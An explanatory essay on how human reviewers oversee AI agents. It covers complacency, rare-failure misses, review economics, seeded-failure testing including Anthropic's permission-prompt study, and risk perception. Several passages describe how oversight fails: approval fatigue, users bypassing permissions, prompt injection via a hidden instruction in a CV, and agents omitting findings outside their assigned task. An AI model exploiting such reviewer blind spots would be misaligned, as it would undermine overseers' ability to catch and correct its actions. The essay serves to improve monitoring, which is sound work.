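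Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh ran the founding experiment on complacency, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (1993). Participants in a simplified flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. When the system missed a fault, the participant was supposed to notice and correct it. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

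People using a system with constant reliability caught about 33% of the faults it missed, against 82% for those using a system whose reliability varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When people only had to watch the gauges, they caught nearly all the faults with either system. The researchers therefore attributed complacency to the way people divide their attention. A consistent system seems to need less attention, so people give more to their other tasks. This is a concern for companies whose AI agents make mistakes at a steady, low rate and whose reviewers answer messages between items.

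In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed that wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from AI. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

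Inaccurate advice can mislead reviewers even when they believe it came from a person. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, cites an earlier experiment with chest X-rays in which physicians who received inaccurate advice performed about 40% worse than those who received accurate advice. It made no difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to an AI or to a human colleague. Some of what people call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to a second opinion.

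Wrong advice from language models has a similar effect, even on people with training in AI. Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six cases to work through with advice from GPT-4o. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either sound advice on every case or advice with errors planted in three of the six. Diagnostic scores averaged 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. Since the second group received bad advice on only half of its cases, the loss on those cases was probably larger than 12 points.

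A much larger trial, *Bias in the Loop* (2025), suggests that the work of fixing an error also affects whether people report it. Jacob Beck, Stephanie Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in an annotation task. Requiring participants to correct the errors they flagged made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Participants sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably than those who favoured automation. The task was less demanding than medical diagnosis, but it resembles a review queue where reviewers can approve an item with one click but must fill in a form to reject it.

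Trials like these include far more wrong advice than the invented company's reviewers would see. Physicians who see a bad recommendation in every second case have some chance to become suspicious, while someone who sees one in 10,000 has almost none, so deference could well be stronger in practice. But researchers choose errors they expect to be tempting, and some real failures are more obvious.

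A supervisor can detect automation bias by giving reviewers the same cases with a correct suggestion, a wrong one, and none. If reviewers do well without a suggestion but badly with a wrong one, the suggestion is misleading them. The supervisor can detect complacency by checking whether reviewers still look at the evidence, such as the order behind a refund. They are more likely to stop looking after a long trouble-free run or when they have other work. Neither pattern depends on how long the reviewer has been on shift.

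### When skipping a review makes sense

Some missed failures result from reasonable decisions about what to check rather than from lapses. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that nobody should call an operator complacent without first working out how often an ideal operator would check. A sensible person with several things to watch will check the reliable ones less often, and will occasionally miss a failure as a result.

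Part of the vigilance decrement may have a similar explanation. Sharpe and Tyndall describe the opportunity-cost model that Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013, in which the mind keeps comparing the value of the current task with the value of doing something else, so attention drifts from a task that rarely brings a reward.

Whether a review pays depends on a simple comparison. It is worth doing when

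chance of failure × catch rate × loss from the failure > cost of the review

At the invented company, 1 action in 10,000 is harmful. Suppose reviewers catch half of the harmful actions they see, and each catch prevents a loss of $5,000. The average review then saves 1/10,000 × 0.5 × $5,000, or $0.25. If a reviewer's time costs $90 an hour, $0.25 pays for 10 seconds of review. The 30-second review assumed earlier costs $0.75, three times what it saves.

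The 20 reviewers cost $10,800 a day for 120 productive hours. If they review 14,400 randomly chosen actions in that time, they prevent an average of $3,600 in losses. Reviewing every action would cost the company $750,000 a day and prevent only $250,000 in losses.

The 10-second estimate is too high because it leaves out the cost of false alarms. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 2, the middle level in the earlier example, would flag about 2.3% of harmless actions while catching half of the harmful ones. If following up each false alarm costs $5, that adds about 11 cents to the average review. The remaining 14 cents pays for between five and six seconds of the reviewer's time.

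The same reasoning suggests that a stricter threshold is partly a sensible response to rarity. A reviewer who wants to minimise total cost should flag an action when the evidence is more likely to come from a harmful action than from a harmless one by at least this factor:

(chance harmless ÷ chance harmful) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ loss prevented by a catch)

With the company's figures, the factor is 9,999 × ($5 ÷ $5,000), or about 10. The same reviewer would then catch 44% of harmful actions and raise false alarms on 1.6% of harmless ones. If harmful actions were ten times as common, the factor would be about 1, and the reviewer would do best to catch 84% and accept a 16% false alarm rate. So even an ideal reviewer who never got tired or careless would miss a much larger share of harmful actions when they became rarer.

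The argument for skipping review counts only the loss that a catch prevents. But if one duplicate refund leads engineers to a fault that has caused hundreds, that catch is worth much more than $5,000. The average loss is also hard to estimate when a few failures cause most of the damage. And the company knows the failure rate only because people have been reviewing the agents' work. If reviewers stop and the agents get worse after an update, the calculation will still favor skipping because it uses the old failure rate.

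A bigger difficulty is that the person deciding whether to review may not bear the loss. Suppose an agent sends a customer's address to a stranger. The company might spend $500 on an apology and paperwork while the customer suffers $4,500 of harm. Counting only its own costs, the company should spend one second on a review. If it counts the customer's harm as well, it should spend ten. The answer is also very sensitive to the size of the harm and the chance of failure:

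| Chance that the action is harmful | Loss counted | Average saving per review | Longest review worth doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $500 | $0.025 | 1 second |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5,000 | $0.25 | 10 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 | $2.50 | 100 seconds |
| 1 in 100 | $5,000 | $25 | about 17 minutes |

Similarly, skipping a careful review can be rational for an individual reviewer and still be bad overall. A reviewer whose manager counts completed items gains nothing from a slow, careful check and loses little when a bad refund goes through. At the software company that He and colleagues followed, developers got credit for merged changes, while whoever worked on the code later would bear some of the burden if it was hard to maintain. Users who approve a coding agent's requests without reading them may likewise save themselves time but harm their employer or customers.

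The best remedy for missed failures depends on how many of them result from a rational choice to skip reviews. If people skip reviews because the reward is too small, a company can make reviews take less effort, select riskier actions for review, or hold reviewers partly responsible for what they miss. If people miss failures despite trying to catch them, incentives will help less.

The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers miss rare failures because they are saving effort or because they cannot help it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that complacency disappeared when people had no other task, which fits a sensible division of attention. In *Bias in the Loop*, people accepted more wrong suggestions when flagging them took more work, which also looks like a response to the effort required. But Mackworth found that urging people to pay special attention did not prevent the decline in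 detection, and radiologists presumably care a great deal about missing a cancer. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* estimates that perhaps half of the cancers missed in screening are missed because they are rare, and describes the effect as largely involuntary. Incentives are therefore more likely to get reviewers to open an order than to help them notice what is wrong with it.

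### From dials and X-rays to code and plans

In most of these experiments, people watched for a brief signal or searched a picture. Reading an agent's code or plans differs from both tasks, so some findings apply to it more than others.

People watching Mackworth's dial missed the double jump if they looked away when it happened. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts such vigilance tasks with medical screening, where an X-ray stays visible until the radiologist has finished with it. A proposed code change also stays on the screen, so a reviewer can lose concentration for a few seconds, return to the same line and miss nothing. Supervising agents live is closer to Mackworth's test, because a dangerous command may scroll past among hundreds of ordinary ones.

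More complicated displays don't necessarily keep people attentive. In a 1978 study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 52 people spent two hours monitoring a simulated air traffic display with 16 targets, each labelled with letters and numbers. As the session went on, they took longer to notice occasional changes to the labels. This task is closer to monitoring an agent dashboard than watching a dial is, but spotting a changed label is still much simpler than judging whether a plan is safe.

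The low-prevalence experiments match a review queue better in one respect, because participants, like reviewers, decide when to stop looking. But the participants knew what a tool looked like and only had to find it, whereas a harmful line of code may look like a harmless one until the reviewer works out what it does. Reviewers also have to follow the code's logic, which may hold their attention better than searching a picture or may exhaust it sooner. The experiments give no reason to favour either possibility.

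Some workplaces have a rough equivalent of Fleck and Mitroff's correction key. If the system holds payments for a minute, a reviewer who approves a refund too quickly and realises a second later can reverse it. The delay would not help a reviewer who never understood that the refund was wrong.

Many harmful actions will also be ones that nobody told the reviewer to look for. Shin recounts a test in which researchers put a picture of a gorilla into chest scans, and 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report it. In another, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning when asked whether the patient had melanoma. A reviewer checking whether a refund matches its order may similarly overlook a stranger's email address in the next field.

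Reviewers who read an agent's summary of its work also depend on what the summary includes. Shin gave language models written radiology cases that each contained a nodule and a life-threatening finding. GPT-4o mentioned the life-threatening finding in nearly every case when asked to report everything significant, but in only 8% of cases when asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule. Given the nodule request, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in 48%. The cases were artificial and the models are no longer the strongest available, but an agent that reports only on its assigned task could leave out what the reviewer needs to know.

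The trials of wrong advice are probably the closest match to reviewing an AI agent's plan. In both cases, a person sees a fluent proposal and has to decide whether to accept it, as physicians did with recommendations from GPT-4o. The main difference is how often the proposal is wrong. Nearly all of the low-prevalence studies used rates above 1%, and the advice trials used much higher ones, so their results can't safely be extrapolated to a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

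The invented company also couldn't settle the question just by watching its staff. The whole team would need about 35 working days of reviewing actions at random to see 50 harmful ones. Even then, the company would know only about the harmful actions that somebody caught or a customer reported.

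## Testing what reviewers catch

A company can get an answer much sooner by hiding known failures among the real actions and counting how many its reviewers flag. Preparing these seeded failures takes effort, but the company cannot calculate a catch rate from the figures it already has, such as how often reviewers approve an action, how often they overrule the agent and how long they spend on each item. The calculation requires knowing how many harmful actions reviewers missed, and nobody has a record of those.

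At the invented company, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of actions, and one who never read them would approve 100%. Override rates are no more informative. Someone who rejects 1 action in 50 at random overrules the agent 200 times as often as the perfect reviewer but catches only 2% of the harm. A reviewer may also reject an action for reasons unrelated to danger. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems distinguish refusing a single action from ruling out the agent's whole approach.

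Trends in these figures are just as ambiguous. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written pull requests in open-source projects during 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell by 22% from people's earliest reviews to their latest. Approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over those months. Yu and colleagues think reviewers were probably becoming less careful with AI-written code. But they had no measure of the code's quality, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. The median time before a review arrived rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which they attribute mostly to waiting in a queue.

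Even accurate timing of each review would be hard to interpret. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a flaw but still passed the automatic checks. Participants found and fixed the flaw in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the flaw and 5.8 minutes on the ones where they missed it. But some of the extra time probably went on repairing the flaw after they spotted it, so a manager who made everyone spend 10.8 minutes might not get the same result.

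Asking reviewers how well they did is not a good substitute for testing them either. In 79% of misses, participants rated their confidence that the code met its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, averaging 4.1 after a catch and 3.5 after a miss. The researchers could make these comparisons only because they had planted the flaws.

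### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic ran the largest test of this kind on an AI agent, using its coding agent, Claude Code. In manual mode, the agent shows the user a permission prompt before it runs a command or changes a file. People tend to scrutinise these prompts less after seeing many of them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Because most commands are harmless, these rates alone can't show whether users read the prompts.

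For the test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the routine one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

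The testers blocked the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated classifier, which decides whether an action may go ahead, and it blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports 800 cases in which only the classifier blocked the command and 6 in which only the tester did. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
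|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The people therefore caught about 5% of what the classifier missed. Requiring both to approve a command would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session explains few of the misses. If testers had kept blocking 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed 874. Most testers approved dangerous commands almost from the start, perhaps because of habits they had formed before the study.

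### How people use permission prompts at work

Many users arrange to see fewer permission prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets Claude Code run certain shell commands without asking. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad in practice. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% had bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed.

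Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more, which is plausible, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Nobody planted a dangerous plan to test how many people would notice it.

Developers' own accounts also suggest light scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Approving without close review was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%), and the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much the developers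 used agents. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

People approve dangerous actions partly because of approval fatigue and partly because some prompts give even a fully alert user too little information to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. In 80, the user had switched to automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was too uninformative to judge. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

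### How much weight the Anthropic study can bear

Anthropic published the results on August 7, 2026, in the post announcing that, a week later, the classifier would replace manual approval as the default on several plans. The company had a commercial interest in the outcome because it wants customers to leave its agents running for longer, and it also chose which commands to test. An independent repeat would therefore be useful, though the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to be explained by small choices in the analysis.

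People may not do as badly at work. The testers were probably less careful than a developer protecting months of work, because they had nothing to lose if a folder was deleted and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. But knowing that someone was evaluating them would have made them more careful, and a clearly dangerous command is easier to recognise than many real failures. On balance, 13.6% is probably too low for developers on important systems, but nobody has measured by how much.

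Each tester also saw only one seeded command. That is enough to estimate the group's catch rate, but not to tell whether one person in seven checks everything or everyone checks occasionally. It also can't show whether the same person becomes less careful over time. Only people with long sessions see 50 prompts before the dangerous one, and people who approve quickly may get through more prompts. Part of the fall from 17% to 5% could therefore reflect who had long sessions. A better test would give everyone the same number of prompts and randomize the position of the dangerous one.

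The post gives no false alarm rate for the testers, which makes their low catch rate harder to interpret. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts, their sensitivity would be about 0.8, well below the 2 of the reviewer in the earlier example. If they refused only 0.5%, their sensitivity would be about 1.5, and more of the low catch rate would be due to an extreme reluctance to refuse anything.

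Outside criticism has focused on the classifier. The software developer Simon Willison, in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), accepted that people who must click "OK" every few steps won't behave safely. But he pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims that it stops attackers from hijacking the agent. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally, which makes sense only if they read more carefully than most of the testers did.

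### Other tests give very different catch rates

No independent team appears to have repeated Anthropic's study, but others have seeded failures in different settings:

| Test | What people had to notice | How common it was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A dangerous command | One per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A flaw in code that passed its checks | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
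| Yan | An action beyond what the user had asked for | 7 of 18 actions | about 60% |
| Li and colleagues | Signs that someone had tampered with the agent | Every task | 8.6% to 25% |

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, divided 113 people without software backgrounds among three permission systems and had them supervise a simulated day of agent actions. Yan's reported counts and differences imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60% of the overreaches. An automated reviewer blocked about 54%, so the large advantage Anthropic found for software didn't appear. People who had written standing rules blocked about 40%. They mostly chose the rule "ask", then approved the overreach when the system asked them.

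Several features made this an easier test. More than a third of the actions were overreaches, participants had only 18 to consider, and they had practised judging examples beforehand. They also supervised everyday tasks such as email and travel, where an action's consequences are easier to understand than those of a shell command.

The lowest rate comes from *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), in which 303 people did realistic jobs, such as choosing the best applicant, with an AI agent's help. The researchers had manipulated the agent in every task, for instance through a hidden instruction in a CV. Among participants who saw only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% said afterwards that they had noticed, or might have noticed, something odd. Among those who got an alert that interrupted them when the output was suspicious, 25% did. Rarity can't explain the misses, but nobody had told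 participants to look for tampering. The benefit of the alert is uncertain because the paper gives conflicting sizes for the groups that saw different warnings.

Because these results differ so much, a company can't assume that its reviewers will match the catch rate in another study. It has to test them on failures from its own AI system.

### Running a seeded test

The company's incidents and customer complaints are the best source of realistic failures. An organiser at the invented company might take a real duplicate refund, change the names and amounts, and put it back in the queue. Some cases should be obvious and others subtle, since a test with only glaring errors will overstate how much reviewers catch. Someone with plenty of time should then confirm that a reviewer could detect each failure from the information on screen, because otherwise a miss may be due more to the interface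 than to the reviewer.

The seeded action must do no harm if a reviewer approves it. Anthropic, for example, changed only the text of the prompt. A company can use fictitious customers and have the payment system refuse any transaction that carries a hidden test marker. It should test that safeguard before sending out the first case. A reviewer who flags a planted leak may set off a real investigation, so the organisers should step in before an engineer spends hours on it. They should also keep test cases out of the company's incident statistics.

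Reviewers should know that tests take place but not when. If the test cases always arrive on Monday morning, the company will measure performance only at that time. Random timing across shifts avoids this and allows a fair comparison between the first and last hour of a shift. The organisers should retire cases after use, since reviewers talk to one another, and remove any visible sign that a case is a test, such as an odd account number. They should also record false alarms on ordinary actions, because otherwise a reviewer who flags everything will get a perfect score.

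How many cases the company needs depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a catch rate p measured on n cases, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For Anthropic's 143 out of 1,053, p is 0.136 and the margin is about 2.1 percentage points, so the interval runs from 11.5% to 15.7%. This interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for whether testers behave like developers at work. If the invented company seeds 100 cases and its reviewers catch 60, the margin is 9.6 points and the interval is roughly 50% to 70%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 cases. If the company repeats the 100-case test later, a change of less than about 14 points in the catch rate could easily be due to chance.

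The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. The company learns much less from a hundred copies of the same faulty refund than from a hundred different ones. The formula is also unreliable when the catch rate is near 0% or 100%. If reviewers catch all 20 leaks in the cases they review, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, but they could still be missing as many as 14% of leaks in the long run.

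Reviewing 100 extra actions takes only 50 minutes in total, so most of the cost lies in preparing them. Results should then go to managers by failure type, because a single average can hide a serious weakness. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of flaws that people resolved ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The invented company's 60 catches might break down like this:

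| Seeded failure | Cases | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate refund | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Leaked address | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Both | 100 | 60 | 60% |

If four in five real failures are leaks, reviewers catch only 42% of the real failures they see. The 60% figure is higher because the organisers planted equal numbers of each kind. Splitting the cases by kind makes each estimate less precise, but the margin for leaks, about 13 points, is still small enough to conclude that reviewers miss most of them.

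### Decades of practice at airport checkpoints

Airports have long tested security staff this way. Software called threat image projection occasionally inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then records whether the screener reports it. Many airports use it to measure detection, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. It also gives screeners feedback on their decisions, which real threats are too rare to provide. The UK regulates its use for cabin baggage, and the defence company QinetiQ says in *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* that it has supported the programme for over 20 years. QinetiQ also claims that projection improves screeners' motivation and vigilance, though it has an interest in making that claim.

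The results are harder to use for judging individuals. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling data until the sample is large enough, using a large library of threats that represents what screeners must find, and allowing for the difficulty of each image, including the angle of the object and the clutter in the bag. Otherwise, two screeners may get different scores only because one had harder bags. At the invented company, five seeded cases a day, shared among the 20 reviewers, would give each reviewer about 60 in a working year. The margin of error on one person's score would still be about 12 points, so the company should be slow to reward or punish anyone on that basis.

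Making test images realistic has remained a problem. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that some projected images look artificial, which could undermine the test. A screener who learns to spot the artefacts will score well without getting better at finding bombs. Reviewers of AI agents could learn to recognise invented customers in the same way.

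Seeding failures can also raise the catch rate it is meant to measure, because people miss a smaller share of failures when failures are more common. Airports want this effect, since more frequent threats may keep screeners alert, but it distorts a company's estimate of how its reviewers perform on an ordinary day. If the invented company planted all 100 cases in one day, harmful-looking actions would be about 70 times as common as usual. If it spread the cases over 20 working days, harmful-looking actions would be about 4.5 times as common, and seeded failures would still outnumber real ones. In either case, the measured catch rate is probably somewhat too high, and reviewers may catch a smaller share of failures once seeding stops.

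The company can estimate the size of this error by planting failures at two rates. Half the reviewers might see one planted failure per 1,000 actions and the other half one per 5,000. If the second group catches a smaller share, the catch rate for work with no planted failures is probably lower still. But with ten people in each group, the second group would need about 70 working days to see 100 planted failures, while the first would see about 500 in that time. If reviewers catch around 60%, only a difference of more than about 10 percentage points could be clearly distinguished from chance.

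A planted failure may also sharpen attention only briefly. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues caught 12 of 24 hidden flaws when the flawed task came right after one with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, occasional tests will do little to keep reviewers alert during the thousands of actions between tests. A company that wants to keep reviewers alert, as well as measure what they catch, would have to plant failures continuously.

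Continuous seeding doesn't settle which failures to include in the library. Reviewers who regularly see planted refunds and leaked addresses may get good at finding both but miss an agent that quietly deletes customer complaints, because nobody thought to plant an example of that.

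## Deciding which failures to watch for

Someone has to think of what could go wrong before anyone can seed a failure, write a reviewer's checklist or set up an alert. What people think of depends largely on how they perceive risk, and their perceptions differ from measured frequency and harm in fairly predictable ways.

### Dread, novelty and ease of recall

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, both put nuclear power first, while a group of professional risk assessors put it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays 7th, but League members ranked them 22nd. The experts' rankings followed annual deaths, while the lay rankings followed how much people dreaded a hazard and how likely they thought an accident was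 to be fatal.

Slovic's review of this research, *Perception of risk* (1987), grouped the qualities that shape how people judge risks into two dimensions. Dread is high for hazards that people feel they can't control, that could kill many at once, or that fall on those who gain nothing from them. Unfamiliarity is high for hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to cause harm. An AI agent that escapes its owner's control would presumably score high on both, while a refund paid twice would score low on both. A manager who asks staff what worries them will therefore hear a lot about escaped agents, regardless of which failures are on record.

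People also judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples, a habit that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named availability. This usually works because common events are easier to recall, but so are vivid events and those in the news. In a study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, people judged homicide about as common a cause of death as stroke, which killed around 11 times as many people. Similarly, a company once sued over a leaked address may have five checklist items about leaks and none about less memorable failures.

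Other people's reactions can add to the effect. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) wanted to explain why risks that experts rate as minor often cause strong public concern and substantial economic effects. They argued that a hazard's impact depends on its physical harm and on how it interacts with psychological, social and cultural processes. At the invented company, a customer might post a screenshot of a rude message from an agent. A director who saw it might then ask about rudeness every morning, and within a week the reviewers would be looking for rude messages.

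### How rare failures vanish from experience

Personal experience tends to mislead people in the opposite direction. If an AI assistant fails badly once in every 1,000 sessions, a user has about a 61% chance of seeing no such failure in 500 sessions (0.999^500).

| Failures seen in 500 sessions | Share of users | Failure rate their experience suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | Zero |
| One | 30% | 1 in 500 |
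| Two or more | 9% | 1 in 250 or higher |

Users can't learn the true failure rate from their own sessions, and most users' experience suggests that the assistant is safe. If it fails in 1 of every 1,000 sessions and 10,000 people use it for 500 sessions each, there will be about 5,000 failures, but about 6,100 people will never see one. Paid reviewers are in much the same position. If a type of failure occurs in 1 of every 100,000 actions, a reviewer who checks 720 random actions a day has an 87% chance of seeing no example in 20 working days.

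People who learn about a risk this way also act as though it were smaller than it is. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment in which 100 students in Israel made a series of choices between two options. Half of the students read the odds. The others clicked two buttons as often as they liked to see what each produced, then chose one for real money. One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better on average, and 64% of the students who had read the odds took it, compared with 28% of those who had learned by clicking. Deciding whether to pay for a review is a similar choice between a small certain cost and a rare large loss.

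Small samples explain much of the difference. The students typically clicked only 15 times before choosing, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability predicted. In the choice described above, all 12 students who had seen the big loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Students also gave more weight to recent results. The second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. A failure that a reviewer saw in March may therefore have little influence on what they check in June.

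Craig Fox and Liat Hadar objected in 2006 that this was mostly sampling error, because people who never see an event are unlikely to give it enough weight. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error is not the whole explanation. If small samples were the only problem, a company could solve it by showing everyone the pooled failure rate. That probably helps, but the effect may wear off. In a later experiment, people knew they were choosing between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. They preferred the certain loss at first, but switched to the gamble after fewer than five rounds of seeing the results. Reviewers may likewise need reminding of the failure rate, since most of what they see every day suggests a lower one.

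These experiments involved small sums and "rare" outcomes with probabilities between 2.5% and 20%, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect is at 1 in 10,000. The direction of the effect is still plausible, and it explains how one team can overestimate the risk of a rogue agent they have only read about while underestimating the risk of an error their own agents make every week.

### Near misses and accepted deviations

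Sometimes a failure occurs where people can see it, but luck prevents the harm. An agent at the invented company might try to email a customer list to an outside address while the mail server happens to be down. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, define near misses of this kind as good outcomes that depended on chance.

People tend to treat near misses as successes. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager similarly for the near miss and the success, but differently for the failure. In further studies, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. They felt safer, although they had not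 necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Showing staff a calculated probability of failure may therefore not be enough to make them cautious.

People can reasonably feel somewhat reassured after surviving an event, because it is weak evidence that similar events are survivable. But the failed email also revealed that the agent will try to send the list, and the mail server will be working next time.

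How people describe a near miss affects how others respond, but perhaps less than a safety manager would hope. According to a research summary by AIHA, an association for workplace health specialists, people take considerably fewer precautions when an account stresses how well the defences held. Accounts that stress luck avoid this, but leave people only about as careful as those who never heard of the near miss. Managers may have more influence over whether staff notice near misses at all. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of NASA, which found that staff recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the project's importance.

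A long series of harmless failures can change what an organisation counts as a failure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA lost in 1986 after hot gas burned through rubber O-ring seals in a booster joint. She later wrote most of the chapter on history in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which traces the same pattern in the loss of a second shuttle after foam broke off its fuel tank and struck its wing.

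The shuttle was designed to fly without seals eroding or foam coming off its tank. When each problem first occurred, engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the shuttle could tolerate it and let flights continue. That decision became a precedent, so later incidents seemed to confirm that the shuttle was behaving as predicted, and engineers gradually accepted worse damage. Foam came off one part of the tank, the left bipod ramp, on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. After the largest foam strike up to that time, in October 2002, managers gave the problem a lower status than earlier ones, and Columbia launched on its final flight three months later.

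Vaughan's chapter in a NASA history of spaceflight (2006) explains why NASA didn't recognise the warnings. Several flights without damage would follow a damaged one, which suggested that a repair had worked. When damage was unusually bad, the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Once damage became frequent, it looked like part of normal operation. NASA did halt launches for problems it recognised as dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct. Foam strikes got less attention because NASA had classified them as a maintenance issue, and engineers examined each one separately.

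The same could happen with AI agents. Suppose an agent at the invented company opens customer records it doesn't need. Someone investigates, finds no harm and labels it "known behaviour". A year later, agents are doing this 200 times a day, sometimes opening other customers' records, and reviewers still pass each case because of the label.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a December 2025 essay. Simon Willison discussed the essay in a post that month. His concern was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Willison (2025) wondered whether anyone would care about the weakness without a headline-grabbing case of economic harm. He had also predicted "a challenger disaster for coding agents security" for 2026, though in August that year he wrote that he would dearly like to be proved wrong. An analogy with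 spacecraft can't establish how likely such a disaster is, but it gives a reason to discount the argument that a practice must be safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

### Do experts worry about the right things?

Consulting experts, who have long disagreed with the public about hazards, is an obvious way to correct for these tendencies. Bostrom describes a 1987 study in *Risk Perceptions* in which specialists at the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals highest among 31 environmental problems. In opinion polls from about the same time, the public ranked chemical waste disposal and water pollution highest and indoor air pollution much lower.

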